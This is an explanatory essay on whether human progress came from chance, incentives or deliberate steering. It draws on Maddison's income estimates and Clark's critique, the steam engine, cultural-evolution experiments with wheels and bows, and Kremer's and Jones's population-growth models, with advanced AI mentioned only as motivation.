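# Luck, Incentives and Deliberate Effort in Human Progress, from Early Culture to Advanced AI

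## What does it mean to say that progress came from luck, incentives or deliberate effort?

Human progress is the long growth in what people can do, from chipping stone to running factories and computers. It is partly self-reinforcing, since more people and more knowledge tend to produce further knowledge. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about why it took the course it did. Some stress accidents and gifted individuals, others competition and incentives that nobody chose, and others projects that people carried out on purpose. The disagreement matters for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the economically and scientifically valuable work that people do. If nobody has ever steered history on a large scale, steering it through the arrival of advanced AI may be very hard.

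### From stone tools to computers

The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago and became extensive within the last 5,000, according to Gurven and Kaplan's *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007). The time since the first farms is therefore roughly half of one per cent of the genus's history. Cities and states appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago. Steam pumps went on sale around 1700, factories spread through Britain later in the 1700s, and electronic computers date from the 1940s.

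The table gives three rough measures of this history. The population ranges for the first three dates come from the U.S. Census Bureau's collection of published estimates. In *The World Economy*, the economic historian Angus Maddison (2001) estimated the later populations, all the incomes, and life expectancy from AD 1 onward. An international dollar, as used here, buys as much in any country as one US dollar bought in the United States in 1990.

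| Date | World population | Yearly income per person (1990 international dollars) | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1–10 million | no estimate | perhaps 21–37 years |
| AD 1 | 170–400 million | 444 | about 24 years |
| 1000 | 254–345 million | 435 | about 24 years |
| 1820 | 1.04 billion | 667 | about 26 years |
| 1998 | 5.9 billion | 5,709 | about 66 years |

The world now has about 8.3 billion people and a life expectancy of 73.8 years, according to *All countries*, a table of UN figures from INED, the French demographic institute.

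The figures in the early rows are less reliable than they look. The highest population estimate for 10,000 BC is ten times the lowest, and the highest for AD 1 is more than twice the lowest. The life expectancy for 10,000 BC is the range that Gurven and Kaplan found among five twentieth-century hunter-gatherer groups, whom they treat as an imperfect guide to the distant past.

Income is the worst of the three. In *A. Maddison*, a review of a later book that revised the same series, the economist Gregory Clark called the figures before 1820 "fictions". His main complaint is that Maddison took about $400 a year as the bare minimum for survival and assigned roughly that income to any society he considered primitive enough. Of the book's 27 figures for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Incomes in 1820, where some real data exist, are mostly well above that, so the assumption itself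 produces growth between the two dates. Clark points out that if Maddison had chosen $700, the figures would show no growth from AD 1 to 1820.

The $400 figure also looks too low. It would buy about 1,500 kilocalories of bread a day and leave nothing for clothes or fuel. Anthropologists recorded a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day among surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators. By Clark's arithmetic, an unskilled worker in a $400 society would earn about 1.55 kg of bread for a day's work, while English labourers in 1209 earned about 7 kg.

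Popular charts still have this problem. Our World in Data notes that the current version of Maddison's database has regional incomes only from 1820. Yet its *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) goes back to AD 1, using growth rates from Maddison's older figures.

Errors of this kind are far too small to explain away the rise since 1820. Even if people in 1820 had twice the income that Maddison gave them, people in 1998 had more than four times as much. The evidence on lifespans is firmer. Our World in Data's *Twice as long* estimates that world life expectancy in 1800 was under 30 years and that probably no country's was much above 40. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025) puts the world average in 1900 at only 32.

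Growing capability did not necessarily make people better off all along. Life expectancy in 1820 was 26 years, within the range for modern hunter-gatherers, even after millennia of farming, cities, ships and eventually printing. The blog Cold Takes guesses that quality of life declined noticeably when farming began, and finds little sign of steady improvement in health or nutrition before the last few centuries. It is therefore clearer to use "progress" only for capability, such as how much energy a society can harness, how fast its transport moves and how strong its materials are, and to treat whether people's lives improved as a separate question.

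### Two senses of luck, two sizes of intention

Someone who calls progress lucky may mean that it depended on chance, in the sense that small accidents could easily have changed the result. One example is a storm that sinks one fleet and spares another.

But the same person may mean that people were fortunate because incentives nobody designed favoured human welfare. Suppose that factories run best with workers who can read. Owners who care only about profit then have a reason to want schools, and children learn to read although no one arranged for the economy to reward literacy. This incentive need not arise by chance. It might arise in every industrial society, even if history were rerun many times, and people would still be fortunate that profit and schooling went together.

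Whether a good result came from chance or from fortunate conditions affects what we should worry about. Chance may produce a bad result next time, while fortunate conditions may change. For example, owners who no longer need literate workers lose their reason to want schools, even without any bad luck.

Intentions also differ in scale. Almost every invention involves somebody trying to do something, so the presence of a purpose does little to show where progress came from. A person or firm with an immediate goal, such as a better pump, has a local intention. Deliberate steering is action taken to bring about a chosen large-scale, long-run outcome, such as a particular kind of economy or political order. Some writers on AI think steering could one day have more influence than the blind forces that came before it, such as evolution and culture.

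Many cases fall between local intention and steering, and Maddison's account of shipping has several. Dutch shipbuilders developed the fluyt, a cheap general-purpose cargo vessel, which is a pure case of local intention. Portugal's preparations for the passage to India were more ambitious, a research project that lasted years and covered ship design, charts, astronomy, winds and currents. Later the British government paid for work on astronomy and on the first reliable marine chronometer. These efforts were organised, expensive and far-sighted. But the Portuguese court wanted a sea route and the trade that came with it, a much smaller thing than the world economy that the route helped to open up, so its project was still local intention rather than steering, despite its large budget.

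### One engine, several explanations

Chance, incentives and intention can all be present in a single event, as with the invention of the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen was an ironmonger from Dartmouth who made and sold mining tools. Flooding was a serious problem in coal and tin mines, and he wanted a better way to pump the water out. In his engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down.

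Mine owners bought Newcomen's steam engine because it kept their mines dry. An owner with a good pump could dig deeper and sell more, which gave neighbouring owners a reason to buy one too. By 1733 there were 104 Newcomen engines at work. James Watt later noticed that the engine wasted a lot of heat because its cylinder cooled and had to warm up again on every stroke. His own design roughly doubled the fuel efficiency. A mill with a steam engine no longer needed a river beside it. Water power remained more important than steam in Britain until after the Industrial Revolution, but railways and coal-burning industrial cities eventually followed.

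An inventor built an engine deliberately, competition spread it, and nobody intended the industrial society that resulted. Chance presumably affected who built the first engine and when.

So luck, incentives and effort do not divide progress into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The flooded mines would have stayed flooded without Newcomen or someone like him, and he would have had no customers without the mines. Asking what percentage of the engine was due to each is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, made a related point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because the surrounding system may resist efforts in one direction and amplify efforts in another. His example is Germany and Japan,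 whose economies returned to roughly their pre-war growth paths within a decade of being devastated in the Second World War.

### Three tests

What evidence can do is answer narrower questions, and three of them are especially useful.

*Would a rerun of history give the same result?* If history were restarted a hundred times from the same date, with different small accidents each time, the same result might turn up in 95 of the reruns or in only five. The less often it turned up, the more chance mattered. Nobody can rerun the history of whole societies, so the evidence has to be indirect, for example from regions that developed in isolation from one another. The answer also depends heavily on the starting date and on how exactly one describes the result.

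*Would someone else have done it?* This is a more limited rerun, with one person or group missing and everything else in place. It can give a different answer from the full rerun. If twenty people were working on a problem, perhaps none of them was essential, but they may have been working on it only because an unlikely war had made it urgent. Timing also matters, since someone who would have done the same work a century later hardly counts as a replacement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gives the example of AI, where researchers had the key ideas for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could try them out, so a long further delay was unlikely. On this view, the cost of computing determined the period in which the breakthrough would happen, and individuals affected only when it happened within that period.

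Ordinary historical evidence, such as letters, patents, company accounts and laws, can show whether anyone aimed at the large-scale outcome. Showing that someone did does not prove that steering worked, because people sometimes aim at things that were going to happen anyway. Steering made the difference only if the outcome was also unlikely without them.

There is no separate test for fortunate conditions. The clearest case would be a result that recurs in the reruns, that nobody aimed for, and that happens to be good for people.

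If history were rerun from 1690, some kind of steam pump looks likely within a few decades, because mines were flooding and Denis Papin in 1679 and Thomas Savery in 1698 had both built devices that used steam. Newcomen's particular engine, in the same year, looks much less certain. In a rerun from Roman Egypt, a steam pump within decades looks less likely. Hero of Alexandria described a simple steam-driven device there in the first century, but some sixteen hundred years passed before anyone sold a steam pump. The rerun test has no agreed answer for industrial society as a whole, since economic historians still dispute what caused it.

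On the second test, Newcomen was probably replaceable, though the evidence is weaker than it first seems. Savery was working on the same problem and already selling a steam pump for mines, but he had not invented the same engine. His pump had no piston, and later engines relied on one to drive machinery. With only Savery's pump, steam-powered mills might have come much later.

The third test is the easiest. Newcomen wanted to drain mines, his customers wanted coal and tin, and Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton wanted engines that would sell. Nothing suggests that any of them was trying to create an industrial civilisation.

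### Why the scale of analysis matters

The best explanation for the steam engine depends on the level of detail, and the same is true of inventions in general. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a largely fixed course and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Its main opponents, the social constructivists, study closely how particular inventions came about, and they find rival designs, dead ends and people who did not know what they were building. In their view, the bicycle did not have to look as it does.

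Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study individual decisions up close tend to conclude that choices matter, while those who study long-run trends tend to conclude that choices matter much less. The philosopher Brey (2003) found a similar gap between technology studies, which mostly works on a small scale, and theories of modernity, which work on a large one. He thought the two were difficult to connect.

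Each camp may be right at its own scale. Dafoe compares the debate to one among people who study how water moves. One group shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that thrown rocks make waves. Then somebody notices that all over the world the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot explain why. The wind and rock specialists would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because no one had yet found the mechanism, though they could reasonably ask for one.

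Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition shapes history. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and gains an advantage. The group must then adopt it too or lose ground. He cites the historian Thomas Hughes on electricity in Britain, where small local power stations suited a preference for local control. They lasted for decades, until their costs became excessive and the country began to build a cheaper national grid in the late 1920s.

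Dafoe himself accepts that military competition has weakened in the modern era, so a mechanism that worked well for most of history may work less well now. Constructivists also object that talk of inevitability discourages people from trying to change anything, but a belief in inevitability could have that effect and still be true.

Almost any outcome becomes inevitable if it is described vaguely enough. "Technology became more powerful" would probably come true in nearly every rerun of history, but it leaves out most of what people care about, including who held the power and how they used it. Some of the broad trends may also not have happened. If Clark is right about the $400, there may have been no slow climb in world income between 1000 and 1820, and so no need for a deep structural explanation of it.

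## How can technology improve without anyone understanding it?

Newcomen knew that condensing steam would leave a partial vacuum. For most of history, people improved their tools with much less understanding of how they worked. Hunters made excellent bows thousands of years before any engineer could calculate the forces inside one.

Many anthropologists explain how technology can improve without anyone understanding it by cultural evolution, which is change in socially learned skills, beliefs and institutions. It happens because people copy some variants more than others or alter them when passing them on. When these changes build up over generations into something no single person could have invented, researchers call it cumulative culture. Some psychologists reply that this account leaves out too much of the thinking people do. If tools can improve without anyone understanding them, then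 a lot of progress needed no one to design or steer it.

### How a bow gets better

When an archer draws a bow, the side facing away from him stretches and the side facing him compresses. Too much of either breaks the wood. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, describe how hunters in different places dealt with this. The simplest solution is a long bow of dense, elastic wood such as yew, because it does not have to bend far. But a long bow is awkward on horseback, and the high Arctic has no suitable wood.

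A short bow has to bend more sharply than a long one, and making it thicker for extra power adds to the strain. Plains Indians, Inuit and Central Asian herders all made short bows that were thin from front to back, wide near the middle and narrow at the tips. The tips usually curved away from the archer, which let the bow store more energy. The makers also backed the wood with sinew, which withstands stretching better than wood does. Riders glued the sinew on, but the Inuit lashed it, probably because their glues failed in cold, damp air.

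No hunter had to work all this out. Suppose a boy notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait holding the sinew. The boy copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. The other two do him little harm, and the plait will spread as long as bows with it usually shoot farther.

Copying can even produce something new. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bow maker in his camp and the plait from the best hunter in the next camp. His bow could be better than any from the previous generation without him having invented anything.

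Small random changes can improve a tool even when nobody understands how it works. If a bow is slightly too short, a tiny random change in its length is as likely to help as to hurt, while a large one will usually make the bow worse. Tinkering with a decent bow is therefore much easier than designing a good one from nothing. Learners who copy a decent bow start with the improvements earlier tinkerers found, which would otherwise be lost when each hunter died.

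Improvement of this kind can be slow. The axes that Europeans traded in North America had a small, rounded back end. Local blacksmiths took at least a century to develop and spread a heavier, flatter one, which made the axe easier to swing accurately and let it double as a hammer.

Other changes spread fast. *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* describes how the bow replaced the atlatl, a lever for throwing darts. A hunter could see that the bow shot farther and more accurately without knowing anything about elasticity. But speed alone does not show that hunters did not understand the bow, because inventions that people understand can also spread fast.

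Intelligence is a poor substitute for skills passed down through generations, at least in the short run. John Franklin's British expedition of the 1840s spent two winters trapped in Arctic ice, the second at King William Island, and everyone eventually died of starvation and scurvy. The Inuit have lived around that island for at least 700 years. Boyd and his colleagues argue that the crew were as clever as the Inuit but did not have enough time to work out how to live there.

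### Where the changes come from

Some changes are copying mistakes. People cannot see a difference in size of less than about 3 per cent, so sizes drift even when people copy carefully. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that measured this drift. In one, each person in a chain resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's version. The sizes in different chains drifted apart at a rate consistent with copying errors of about 3.4 per cent. When people modelled clay figurines by hand, the errors were about 8 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for everyone else.

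Errors like these make tools more varied but not better on average. For tools to improve this way, people have to copy the lucky errors and drop the rest.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, name three main sources of innovation: serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement. Serendipity includes copying errors as well as more familiar accidents, such as when Charles Goodyear accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove and noticed that it became tougher instead of melting. Goodyear already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber, and someone who didn't might have missed the importance of the accident.

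The ship's rudder is an example of recombination. Medieval ships steered with large paddles mounted on their sides. Baltic shipbuilders then began hanging a rudder from the stern on iron hinges, and Boyd and his co-authors think they probably combined a fixed rudder from Norse trading ships with hinges developed for castle and cathedral doors. The light bulb is closer to incremental improvement, since at least 22 people had made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced versions that sold.

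It is hard to tell how much each source contributes. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples and that they know of no systematic study of serendipity. A list of famous accidents leaves out all the inventions that involved no accident.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts, a selection term and an alteration term. For boats, the selection term is the change from people copying some boats more than others. The alteration term is the change from learners building boats that differ from the ones they copied.

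Let *z* be a boat's speed and *w* the number of copies people make of it. Let *d* be the average amount by which those copies are faster than the original, and let *W* be the average of *w* across all the boats. Then:

change in average speed = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × *d*) / *W*

Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when people make more copies of the faster boats. E is the average over all the original boats.

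Suppose a village has three boats with speeds of 4, 5 and 6, an average of 5. People copy the two slower boats once each and the fastest one twice, and then the old boats rot. If the copies are exact, the new boats have speeds of 4, 5, 6 and 6, an average of 5.25.

The equation gives the same answer. The average number of copies is 4/3, and the average of *w* × *z* is (4 + 5 + 12) / 3 = 7. The covariance is 7 − (4/3 × 5) = 1/3, and dividing that by 4/3 gives a selection term of 0.25. If each learner also makes the new boat 0.1 faster than the one they copied, the alteration term is 0.1 and the average rises from 5 to 5.35.

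Learners can also make a technology worse. If every copy were 0.3 slower than the original, the alteration term would be −0.3, and the average would fall to 4.95 even though people still preferred the fastest boat. A difficult skill can decline in this way when a community has too few experts to copy, which is one reason population size matters.

The equation describes change without explaining it, and it holds whatever the causes are, but it helps show where researchers disagree. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, distinguishes two schools. One borrows its models from population genetics and stresses selective copying, while the other draws on cognitive science and stresses how learners transform what they receive.

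Neither term measures understanding. A learner who tries five random changes, times each one and keeps the best adds to the alteration term without understanding why that change works. Another may choose which boat to copy because he knows why it is fast. Researchers have to measure understanding separately to find out how much of it people need.

### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex, a researcher in cultural evolution, and three colleagues ran an experiment on this question in 2019. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on two things. Weights close to the axle made it easier to spin, because they lowered its moment of inertia. It also got a better start when its centre of mass was in the right place off the axle.

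The participants were French university students, arranged in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries at making the wheel faster. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more for fast wheels, both their own and the next student's.

According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the time to cover the metre from about 29 seconds to 25. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the students closed more than 70 per cent of the initial gap.

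The students' understanding did not improve. After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and about 4.5 in the fifth.

Derex and his colleagues then ran another 14 chains in which students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding again hardly changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Students who inherited a theory about only inertia or only the centre of mass came to understand that factor better and the other one worse.

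The experiment tested only part of the process that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe. Each student had exactly one successor, so nobody could choose a better person to copy. If the students are the population in the Price equation, the selection term is zero, and all the improvement came from students altering what they inherited and watching what happened.

The study also gave no lone student 25 tries, so it cannot show that a chain does better than one persistent person. Derex and colleagues have since argued that this comparison is less fair than it sounds, because a lone learner remembers everything he has tried, while a chain loses some of that knowledge at every handover. But the lone learner may also get bored.

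*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 200 participants, tested the effects of different theories. Forty people received no theory, and the rest were split into groups of 40 that received either a correct theory, one covering only inertia, one covering only the centre of mass, or a misleading one. Everyone then had five paid tries at the wheel and a final try that paid triple.

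People tended to keep the theory they were given. At the end, 30 per cent of those given the misleading theory still wrote it down as their own, compared with none of those who started without a theory. For the correct theory, the figures were 45 per cent and none. The centre-of-mass theory also persisted. The inertia theory seemed to persist too, but chance could explain that result.

Participants tried nearly five different wheels in five tries, whether or not they had a theory. But those with a theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they learned little about other designs. Professional engineers can get stuck in much the same way. Early designers of aircraft gas turbines attached the blades to the disc too close to the hot part of the blade. The disc overheated, so they had to make it from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to find the solution,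 which was to increase the distance.

The follow-up also weakens one conclusion from 2019, when passing on theories had looked useless. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory in the 2019 study received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. In 2025, 47 per cent of the people who received the correct theory finished with a wheel that matched it, compared with none of those who received no theory. A good explanation can evidently help, but the students in 2019 rarely came up with one.

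### Did people understand more than the test showed?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues suspected that the 2019 test was the problem. Each question offered three answers (the first wheel, the second wheel, or no difference), and "no difference" was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that students may have expected each answer to be right about a third of the time, and so would have lost marks for a reason unrelated to their understanding of wheels.

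Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues in Lyon rebuilt the wheel for *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They wrote two tests of 24 questions without the bad option, and also tested people who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The bad option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it does not by itself explain why they stayed flat in 2019, but it could easily have hidden a modest rise.

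*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which people received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Speed and understanding still rose together, and the designs converged over the generations. Faithful copying explains this poorly, since there was less to copy. Osiurak attributes it to technical reasoning, the ability to reason, often without words, about how physical objects behave. Learners who reason well can reconstruct the missing information.

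Brain imaging provides some support for this. In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) found that brain areas earlier work had linked to technical reasoning were more active when people watched videos of someone making a tool, or teaching how to make one, than when they watched someone move objects around. The researchers expected the same result when people saw only the tool at three stages of its making, but they did not find it. They also did not test whether the viewers understood the tools better afterwards.

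A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the wheel experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and found the same rise in speed, as reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the question-and-answer test were unrelated to theory grades or wheel speed. They concluded that the original test was flawed because people had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them.

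That is a serious criticism, but the theory grades also have a problem. Every chain in Gothenburg passed its theories on, so a person could write a good theory partly by improving on the last one. The grades may show that explanations accumulate improvements, as wheels do. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes how this could happen with arrows. One generation believes that hawk feathers work best because hawks fly fast. Somebody later realises that the twist in the feathers is what matters, and that twisted turkey feathers, which are easier to get, would work even better.

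Högberg and colleagues object more broadly to all three wheel studies, including their own. Participants moved the weights through a computer, and many did not notice at first that the wheel in front of them was real. A hunter, by contrast, handles bows from childhood and depends on them for food. The experiments may therefore be better evidence about literate students at a screen than about early toolmakers.

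Even if understanding did rise with speed, it is not clear which caused which. People might build faster wheels because they understand them, or they might come to understand wheels by watching fast ones roll. The Lyon and Gothenburg results fit both possibilities. Derex et al., in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, also point out that Osiurak's account neglects the time and energy it takes to work things out for oneself. Copying takes little of either, even for people who could have reasoned their way to the answer.

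### What Hadza bow makers know

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied bow makers among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, rather than relying on students or screens. The Hadza still hunt with bows, and more than 95 per cent of the men own one. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Harris and Wood lived with them for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot, such as whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat farther from the wood.

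The Hadza bow makers understood only some of the trade-offs. Older men knew no more about the mechanics than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than attempts to make them shoot better. Yet the bows are powerful and versatile, and they provide most of the Hadza's meat.

This is probably the best evidence that a community can keep making a sophisticated tool with only partial understanding. It is weaker evidence about how the tool first arose, because the men Harris and Wood interviewed had inherited a finished design, and those who developed it may have understood it better or worse than their descendants do. Harris does not think researchers have to choose between the two theories, since some features of the bow seemed to depend on causal knowledge.

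People may pass on explanations mainly when they need them. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, participants played a fishing game and left messages for their successors. When conditions stayed the same from one generation to the next, they mostly wrote down which bait to use. When the effects of the bait changed between generations, they wrote more often about which fish to aim for, which was still useful after the change. Only the groups in stable conditions improved over the generations. A recipe works well while conditions stay the same, and a traditional bow maker's materials and prey may change slowly enough for a recipe to be all he needs.

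### Blind or directed?

Genetic mutations are blind, meaning that they do not arise because an organism needs them. Some social scientists have argued that culture does not evolve, because evolution is blind and people have foresight. Some cultural evolution researchers have replied that new cultural variants are blind too, and that only selection gives them a direction.

The students in the wheel experiment understood the wheel poorly, but they did not move the weights at random. They usually kept the centre of mass at the axle or moved it up and to the right, where it helped the wheel to start. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. Boyd and colleagues also allow for some understanding. They suggest that individual learning may act like a high rate of mutation in useful directions, and that the results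 then spread mostly through people copying success.

Mesoudi, who worked on the wheel experiments with Derex, thinks both extremes are wrong. He argues that people direct cultural variation in several ways, and that this is no reason to give up on cultural evolution. Selection can act on deliberate variants as well as accidental ones. He wants researchers to pay more attention to where the direction comes from. In the wheel studies, it came from hunches about physics and inherited theories, some of them false.

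The people involved also have small, local aims. A student wants the next wheel to roll faster, a hunter wants a bow that will not snap, and Newcomen wanted a better pump. Whoever first tied sinew to the back of a bow was presumably trying to stop it breaking, and did not foresee the bow that Plains Indians would later shoot from horseback.

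## How does progress feed on itself?

A hunter who copies the best bow he can find does better if he has many bow makers to choose from. A larger community also has more accidents and more tinkering, so more improvements turn up for people to copy. If better bows let the community feed more children, some of those children will grow up to improve bows. This is the idea feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people.

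Economists have written this feedback loop as an equation that fits the growth of world population surprisingly well. Anthropologists have a related model of small communities, where skills may disappear faster than people can improve them. The evidence for this second model is much more disputed.

### Kremer's equation

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Inventing a plough costs the same whether ten farmers use it or ten million. He then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so that twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *g* is inventiveness per person:

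growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

His other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to get by, more of their children survive, until the extra mouths have used up the gain. Technology therefore limits population. Land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds a little less food than the last. Let *s* be land's share of output, which Kremer puts at one-third as a generous estimate. A 1 per cent improvement in technology then supports about 3 per cent more people, and:

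growth rate of *p* = (growth rate of *A*) / *s* = (*g* / *s*) × *p*

The growth rate of *p* is the number of people added each year, d*p*/d*t*, divided by *p*. Multiplying both sides by *p* gives:

d*p*/d*t* = *k* × *p*², where *k* = *g* / *s*

Exponential growth instead follows d*p*/d*t* = *r* × *p*, where the growth rate *r* is constant. A population growing at 1 per cent a year doubles about every 70 years, whether it starts at a million or a billion.

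In Kremer's equation, the percentage growth rate rises with the population, *p*. Each year, 1/*p* falls by *k*. For the population to double, 1/*p* has to fall by half, which takes 1/(2*kp*) years. So a population twice as large doubles in half the time. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125. These times add up to 2,000 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite population. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

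In 1960 three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a similar curve and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a prediction Kremer assumes was a joke.

Still, the curve matched population growth for a long time. In Kremer's figures, the world had 170 million people in AD 1. Estimates between his dates suggest that the population doubled in about 1,150 years, then in about 580, 145, 75 and 35. The third doubling came sooner than the halving rule predicts. A sixth doubling on schedule would have brought the population to nearly 11 billion by about 2010, a level it has not yet reached.

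Kremer also compared population with its growth rate in 37 periods since 1 million BC. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. The figure fell to 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight, because the short modern periods of very fast growth no longer dominated the result.

The loop applies to the whole pool of people who share ideas, which may be much larger than a country. Belgium is rich despite its small population because Belgians can use what everyone else has invented.

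### Five regions cut off by the sea

If the size of a population affects its progress, populations of different sizes should progress at different speeds when they have no contact. Rising seas created a rough natural experiment after the last ice age. From around 10,000 BC, they flooded land bridges and separated the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all five regions started with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, so the larger regions had more people. He then compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

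| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | none |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and calendars. Mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can come in 24 orders, so if technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

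Those odds are stronger evidence against coincidence than against other explanations. A large landmass probably also has more plants and animals worth domesticating, and that alone could produce the same ranking. The predictions in the table are also mixed. Kremer's equation gets Australia and Tasmania roughly right but predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. To match the Old World, he had to make *k* about six times the value he got from world population. He attributes part of the gap to poor estimates for 10,000 BC and to differences in land quality.

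### Diminishing returns and fewer children

World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990. According to Kremer's simple equation, technology should have improved at more than twice the speed by the end of that period, and it did not. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation that avoids the problem:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*A* is still the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how much it improves in a year. *L* is the number of people looking for ideas, and *δ* (delta) is how productive they are. *λ* (lambda) measures the effect of more people joining the search. It is below 1 if they often duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they help each other enough to outweigh the duplication. *φ* (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if new ones are harder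 to find because the easy ones are already taken.

Kremer's simple version sets both *λ* and *φ* to 1. Jones argued that *φ* is less than 1, in which case a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. If *φ* is 0, for example, they add the same amount to technology every year. If technology then takes 100 years to double, the next doubling takes 200 and the one after that 400.

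Diminishing returns would not have stopped the old loop, because better technology also led to more people looking for ideas. If we put Jones's equation into a Malthusian economy, the growth rate of population is proportional to *p* raised to the power *λ* − *s*(1 − *φ*). If *λ* is 1, *φ* is 0 and *s* is one-third, that power is two-thirds, so a population eight times as large would grow four times as fast in percentage terms. This is still much faster than exponential growth.

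Falling birth rates did stop this loop, because new ideas no longer lead to a larger population. Kremer argues that technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose. Among poor people, higher incomes had meant more surviving children. But as people became richer they had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more income for the time they spent raising them. In his figures, population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. It has averaged about 1.2 per cent since 1990.

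In Jones's equation, technology's growth rate eventually settles at *λn* / (1 − *φ*), where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With Kremer's rough estimates of 1.2 for *λ* and 0.4 for *φ*, technology grows twice as fast as the number of researchers, or 2 per cent a year if that number rises by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, new ideas keep coming but technology's growth rate drifts towards zero. If the number shrinks by a steady percentage every year, technology approaches a ceiling.

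A country can put this off by moving more of its people into research or by educating people who never had the chance, but the size of its population limits both. The old loop could start again only if people had more children as they grew richer, or if something other than people, such as AI, did the research.

### How a small group can lose a skill

Very small populations have a different problem, which is keeping the ideas they already have. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, point out that a small, isolated society produces few inventions and can lose complex technology through bad luck or incomplete teaching. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already modeled this idea, starting from the Price equation.

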